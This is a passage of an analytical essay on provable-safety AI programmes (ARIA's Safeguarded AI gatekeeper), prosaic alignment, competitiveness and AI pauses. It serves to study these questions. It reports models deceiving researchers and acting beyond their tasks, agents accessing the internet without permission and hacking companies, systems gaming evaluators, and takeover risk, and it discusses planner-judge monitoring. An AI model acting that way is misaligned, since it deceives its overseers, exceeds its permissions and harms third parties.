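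That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a capable AI may keep its knowledge in a network that nobody can read, and may succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes. A certificate needs a model that people can audit, and it has to cover every way a plan could cause the specified harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety by design among its research priorities but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

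Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. No method can verify every possible computer program, but programmers can choose to write programs that a method can verify. He also passed on a forecast that AI would match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026. AI provers have since improved a great deal. However, Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted whether it would help enough with modelling and measurement before the dangerous systems arrived.

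Specifying harm is a separate difficulty, even when everything involved is software. Another reader asked Omohundro how anyone could prove that a program would never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Each message the program sends might be harmless on its own, yet the sequence could crash the server. It is much easier to specify what a program should do than all the ways it might damage something else.

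As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some normal baseline and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Somebody still has to choose the baseline and put values on outcomes. ARIA, which later funded davidad's work, gave a sample specification that uses doing nothing as the baseline. The chance that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 0.01 percent. This sensibly allows a grid controller to cut off one district to prevent a national blackout, since that district would have lost power anyway. But it also allows the controller to let a preventable blackout happen, so the specification needs a further requirement that the controller do its job.

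Davidad answers that a specification need not capture everything people value. It only has to rule out the worst outcomes and secure a basic minimum, as laws do. A conservative rule can forbid many harmless actions and still be useful. But a powerful AI searching for the best policy may find one that satisfies the rule while going against what people intended. It may also exploit gaps in the world model. In the grid example, the 1 percent chance that the model omits something relevant has to hold for the policy the AI chose. An estimate based on how human engineers run the grid could be much too low, because an AI that tries millions of policies is more likely to find one that performs well only because of an error in the model.

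Robin Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that some of these limits are fundamental. Young uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as harm must be incomplete, and reports a proof that even simplified versions of an AI verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The second result matters less here, because a valid solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, and certificates are meant to exploit this difference between solving and checking. The incompleteness of specifications is a more serious problem, since a checker can only apply the specification it has.

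Finally, a buyer has to know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A manufacturer might have changed a component or hidden a back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer that runs it. Dickson concluded that proofs about physical systems would require continuous inspections, which AI companies would probably resist. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware. They propose building up from simple verified components, including sensors that erase their secret keys if tampered with. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

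### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA appointed davidad as a programme director and backed his Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. His plan, which ARIA first published in early 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only after a proof that it would stay within agreed limits. ARIA divided the work into three areas and meant each to refute a common objection:

- **Scaffolding** would provide languages for world models, specifications and proofs, along with a checker. It was a response to the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
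- **Machine learning** would train a controller with a certified safety bound that also outperformed uncertified ones in simulation. Sceptics said such a system could not compete economically.
- **Applications** would put a safeguarded AI to work in a real organisation, against the claim that nobody would use one. Possible settings included grid balancing, clinical trials and mobile networks.

The larger goal was an agreement between countries to use highly capable AI only behind gatekeepers. Davidad thought countries might agree to this if it would make the world safe within 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. ARIA presented the argument as a simple game in which people currently expected the safe route to take 30 years and yield 3 percent, so no country would want to cooperate. A successful programme might change those expectations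 to 13 years and 6 percent. Each country would then do best to cooperate, provided it expected the others to cooperate too.

The early money went mostly to theory and preparation. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to jointly define the languages in a single document about as long as a dissertation. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams were working on applications. ARIA reserved £18 million for a single non-profit to do the machine learning. Conjecture's reported grant would be part of the bidding round for that money.

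ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase in November 2025, shortly before the deadline for full applications. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected most of the abilities the programme needed to come "by default" from AI companies, and thought ARIA would probably have chosen no winner. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

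A second reason ARIA gave for changing course, in its revised plan of May 2026, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient to AI. ARIA had also dropped its next round of funding for physical applications, explaining that events had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects the public much less if people can use an equally powerful model without one.

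Better AI from other companies helps davidad's original idea by making proofs easier to produce. But the loss of hope for an agreement removes the main reason to expect that anyone would have to use gatekeepers.

### The turn to cybersecurity

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director, and davidad became a technical adviser. Her May 2026 plan runs to the end of 2027 and covers tools and applications. The tools are for large groups of AI agents that write and check proofs in parallel, while people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and grid balancing and other physical systems are still planned for later.

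Software avoids much of Dickson's objection, because a program is already a formal object. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to find an input that makes the program do something its designers did not intend, so a proof that no such input exists would stop the attack. ARIA's call for proposals limits this claim to "pure cyber", which excludes tricking employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks from hardware. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost.

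The main obstacle has been the labor that verification requires. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this work. It cites a 2025 study in which Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27 percent in the proof language Lean. Failed attempts take time and computing power but do not make the result less safe, because the checker rejects them.

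ARIA also plans to test whether the proofs are about the right things. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break it, and everyone uses the last week to review the attacks and choose a new target. ARIA includes the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and its assumptions may fail in use. Ammann likewise wrote in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and the assumptions beneath it. A successful attack on a verified program would give some evidence of how large the gap is between what was proved and what happens in use. The 1 percent in the grid example was only an assumption about that gap.

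By November 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that confines AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Confining an agent is closest to the original gatekeeper, but proving that an agent cannot escape does not prove that its permitted actions are safe. Most of the other work would protect society from attacks by AI without making any AI's plans safer.

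Results are still preliminary. An earlier applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and is now developing tools with companies. ARIA has not reported a working controller with a certified safety bound in a power grid, a supply chain or any other physical system. It has not yet published any findings from the red team. It planned to start the first cybersecurity cycle in September 2026.

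## The objections from competitiveness and short timelines

MIRI's programme and Conjecture both ended before anyone had a replacement for deep learning, and ARIA has not reported a certified controller in any physical system. In November 2016, before most of this work began, Paul Christiano argued that alignment research should focus on the methods developers already use.

### The case for prosaic alignment

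Christiano thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AGI could be built by scaling up known methods, without new ideas about how intelligence works. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had done surprisingly well against programs that relied on somebody understanding how to think. Even if a new idea were needed, he expected AGI to use many of the same techniques and so raise many of the same alignment problems.

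He also thought research could start at once, because ideas for alignment depended little on details that people would learn only by building AGI, such as the exact structure of the network. There is a limit to how much not knowing those details can slow research. Suppose each possible design needs entirely different alignment work, and the most likely design has a 25 percent chance of being the right one. Researchers who work only on that design have a 25 percent chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most four times as productive (1 ÷ 0.25).

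The case for aligning deep learning is strongest if AGI comes soon. AGI would then be more likely to come from known methods, because there would be little time to invent others. Each hour of alignment research would also matter more, because people would have done less of it. Christiano guessed that an hour was worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI came within 15 years. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 20 percent. Early AGI then has a weight of 10 × 0.2 = 2 and later AGI a weight of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so early AGI accounts for about 71 percent of the research's expected value even though it is less likely.

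Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align such a system. Christiano replied that such claims are very hard to establish, because they cover every method anyone might try. If the problem had no solution, serious attempts would at least help show why. Strong evidence of this would show developers that they could not build AGI first and catch up on alignment later, and it might persuade them to coordinate or try a different kind of AI.

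Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what training produces. An image classifier can handle ordinary photographs and still fail on one with imperceptible alterations. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave similar flaws in an AGI, whose own search for effective actions would then lead it into the situations where the flaws mattered. Christiano answered that developers could keep training the system on whatever unusual situations it got into, and that it would not have to match their intentions exactly as long as it stayed well clear of anything irreversible. His hope depends on this caution reducing the system's abilities only slightly, and on developers being able to train away failures so rare that they may never see one in the laboratory.

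Christiano's expectation about how AGI would be built has held up much better than his 10 percent figure required. His expectation about evidence has held up less well, because deep learning's successes and failures have not been clear enough to reassure its critics or persuade its developers to stop.

### Competitiveness and time

A safer AI system can work as designed and still fail to protect anyone if other developers use more powerful systems. Christiano imagined a world in which everyone agrees to use only limited AI that people can control. Any developer could gain by secretly using a stronger system, and if the stronger systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could overtake the majority who kept the agreement.

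Evan Hubinger distinguishes two ways in which a safer system has to compete. A system is training competitive if a developer with a modest lead could build it without losing that lead. A verified grid controller that matches its rivals but takes ten extra years to develop is not. A system is performance competitive if, once built, it does what people want from advanced AI as well as the alternatives do. A chess program that loses to AlphaZero fails this test, even if anyone can build it in a week and understand it completely.

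MIRI gave up training competitiveness in advance when it ruled out matching machine learning on efficiency or speed of development, and Conjecture also expected its path to be slower. Scientist AI could start from existing models, which helps with training, but a company that wants an agent will not accept a system that only answers questions. Alignment methods for deep learning also have drawbacks, but developers can add them to models they are already building. Developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent, partly because it made chatbots more useful.

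An invented example shows how the obstacles combine. Suppose a new paradigm has a 20 percent chance of being ready in time, a 30 percent chance of adoption if it is ready, and an 80 percent chance of working if developers adopt it:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.048, or 4.8 percent

If the field had to choose one strategy, the new paradigm would be the better choice only if aligning deep learning had less than a 4.8 percent chance of success. If government enforcement raised the new paradigm's chance of adoption to 90 percent, that threshold would rise to 14.4 percent.

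The field can pursue both approaches, so donors and researchers should ask what another project would add. A project that raised the chance of readiness from 20 to 21 percent would add 0.24 percentage points to the chance of success, or 0.72 points with enforcement. That could be more than they would add by joining a crowded area of prosaic alignment, even if prosaic alignment is the better bet overall.

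Short timelines lower the chance of readiness. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He relies heavily on a November 2026 assessment by the independent evaluator METR of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many people revised their estimates after that assessment, though many sceptics remain. ARIA, in arguing for an international agreement, assumed that the safe route would take 13 years even after a successful programme. If the chance of readiness is 2 percent instead of 20, the total in the example falls to 0.48 percent, and enforcement raises it only to 1.44 percent.

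### Is deep learning beyond alignment?

Supporters of a new paradigm can reply that if nobody can align deep learning, its lower cost doesn't matter, and even a 0.48 percent chance of success with a new paradigm is better. MIRI comes close to this position, since it expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence. OpenAI had planned an October release for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. It cancelled the release in September, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive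 researchers during testing and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. The tests caught the problem and OpenAI gave up a product because of it, but the best training methods the company had still produced a model that tried to deceive people.

Passing such tests would not settle the matter either. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned that systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator appears to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

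AI systems behaved worse outside tests. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and hacked other companies.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) treats such incidents as evidence for an old theoretical worry that training agents to get as much reward as they can could teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

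His other estimates allow a rough check. He gives perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover at significantly more than 10 percent if they go ahead at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply that superintelligence built this way would take over in more than 30 percent of cases. That risk is alarming, but it is compatible with a chance of success far above 4.8 or 14.4 percent. The evidence from 2026 does not establish that deep learning systems cannot be aligned, though like the earlier evidence, it comes from systems that people could still shut down.

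### davidad's change of mind

The most optimistic reading of recent models comes from davidad, who designed the Open Agency Architecture. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a 2026 exchange with Conjecture co-founder Gabriel Alfour, he proposes that leading models came to understand what it means to be good sometime between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He calls goodness a "natural abstraction", meaning a concept that different minds would arrive at independently because it fits the structure of the world. He compares it to integrals, which take many tricks to calculate, but aliens would probably find the same concept and much the same tricks.

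Davidad held a similar view years earlier but gave it up after DeepMind's Go program beat a human champion in 2016. That victory suggested to him that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without acquiring any wisdom. He still thinks AlphaZero, which learned without human examples, shows how to build an amoral optimizer. But he argues that language models are different because they learn from human literature before they start to pursue goals. He now thinks the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. In Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says the default path of development probably leads to an acceptable outcome. He puts the risk that it won't at 5 to 8 percent, which he still considers unacceptable.

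Alfour replied that no human or machine has discovered such a concept. If people had a real understanding of goodness, he would expect it to settle some long-standing moral disputes, improve how democracies make decisions, and show how to raise children well. He also thinks davidad looks for goodness in the wrong place. He argues that most of what people know about goodness lies in how they have built their societies, and that a model might talk like a decent person and still be terrible at holding power, as most decent people would be.

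They also disagreed about evidence. Davidad regained his confidence largely by talking to models, and says that people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour thinks long conversations with a model reshape a person's associations and taste, so its answers come to seem wise. He would put more weight on placing models in many realistic moral situations and classifying what they do. Alfour's test is better, because someone who has never spoken to the model can repeat it.

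Davidad accepts that models often deceive their users. He compares them to a calculus student who has grasped differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam, and he partly blames their reward-driven training in coding. This concession matters more for safety than whether goodness is a natural concept, since a model can understand goodness without acting on it. Davidad would not use today's models in critical systems without formal verification, and he still works on tools for it. His change of mind therefore removes much of his reason for thinking a new paradigm is necessary, but he still has reason to want proofs.

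### Help from AI

AI may also make an alternative to deep learning possible much sooner. Patel describes the main hope for alignment as letting AI systems find the solution during an "intelligence explosion", in which they rapidly improve their successors. The same systems could in principle design a replacement for deep learning. ARIA had a modest version of this idea, as it was confident that AI companies would supply most of the abilities it needed.

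How much AI could speed up work on an alternative depends on how much of that work people still have to do. Suppose an alternative needs 13 years of work. If AI does 11 of those years' work ten times faster, but people still need two years to review world models and agree on specifications, the project would take 3.1 years (11 ÷ 10 + 2). The same AI would also speed up ordinary deep learning, so the alternative could still be ready too late.

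Somebody also has to check the work. In a December 2022 discussion with Alfour, Christiano described training one AI to make plans and another to judge them, using the same data and underlying network so that the judge could draw on whatever the planner knew. Alfour worried that the planner would gain abilities by using tools and storing notes externally, in ways the judge's training had not covered. Christiano asked why whatever helped the planner would not also help the judge, and Alfour had no explanation that satisfied him. A proof checker would verify the proofs in davidad's scheme, but not the world model or the specification, where an untrustworthy AI could do the most damage.

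### Buying time

Coordination could make up for a lack of competitiveness. If every developer has to use the safer system, or wait for it, the safer system does not need to be as cheap or capable as its rivals.

In 2022, Christiano expected concern about AI to delay development by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical bad scenario. He thought that demonstrations of misbehaviour, or even a failed attempt by an AI to seize power, would persuade the leading companies. Alfour doubted that laboratory demonstrations would convince anyone, and thought a capable AI would not try to seize power in the real world until it expected to succeed. The summer's incidents were the kind of visible warning that Christiano had hoped for, and OpenAI held back one model, but the industry as a whole kept going.

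Christiano's position has become much more urgent. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he estimated a 4 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. By November he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because otherwise an adversary could steal the methods and race ahead when a careful company slowed down. He thinks securing them would take at least several months, and possibly six to 12. He was speaking as a private citizen, and admits that few people share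 his view.

MIRI wants a much longer halt. Its *Summary* (2026) of a draft agreement between the United States and China proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. The agreement is partly meant to gain time for research into designing superhuman minds safely.

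A pause of six to 12 months could give companies time to improve their security, but it would be too short for a 13-year programme. A halt of the kind MIRI proposes might be long enough, although it would also give researchers more time to align deep learning. It could also obstruct work on a new paradigm. MIRI's draft restricts research into training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power it needs, and a new paradigm good enough to compete with deep learning could easily do either. Its developers would need permission from inspectors, who would have to judge whether the new method was safe before anyone had used it at full scale.
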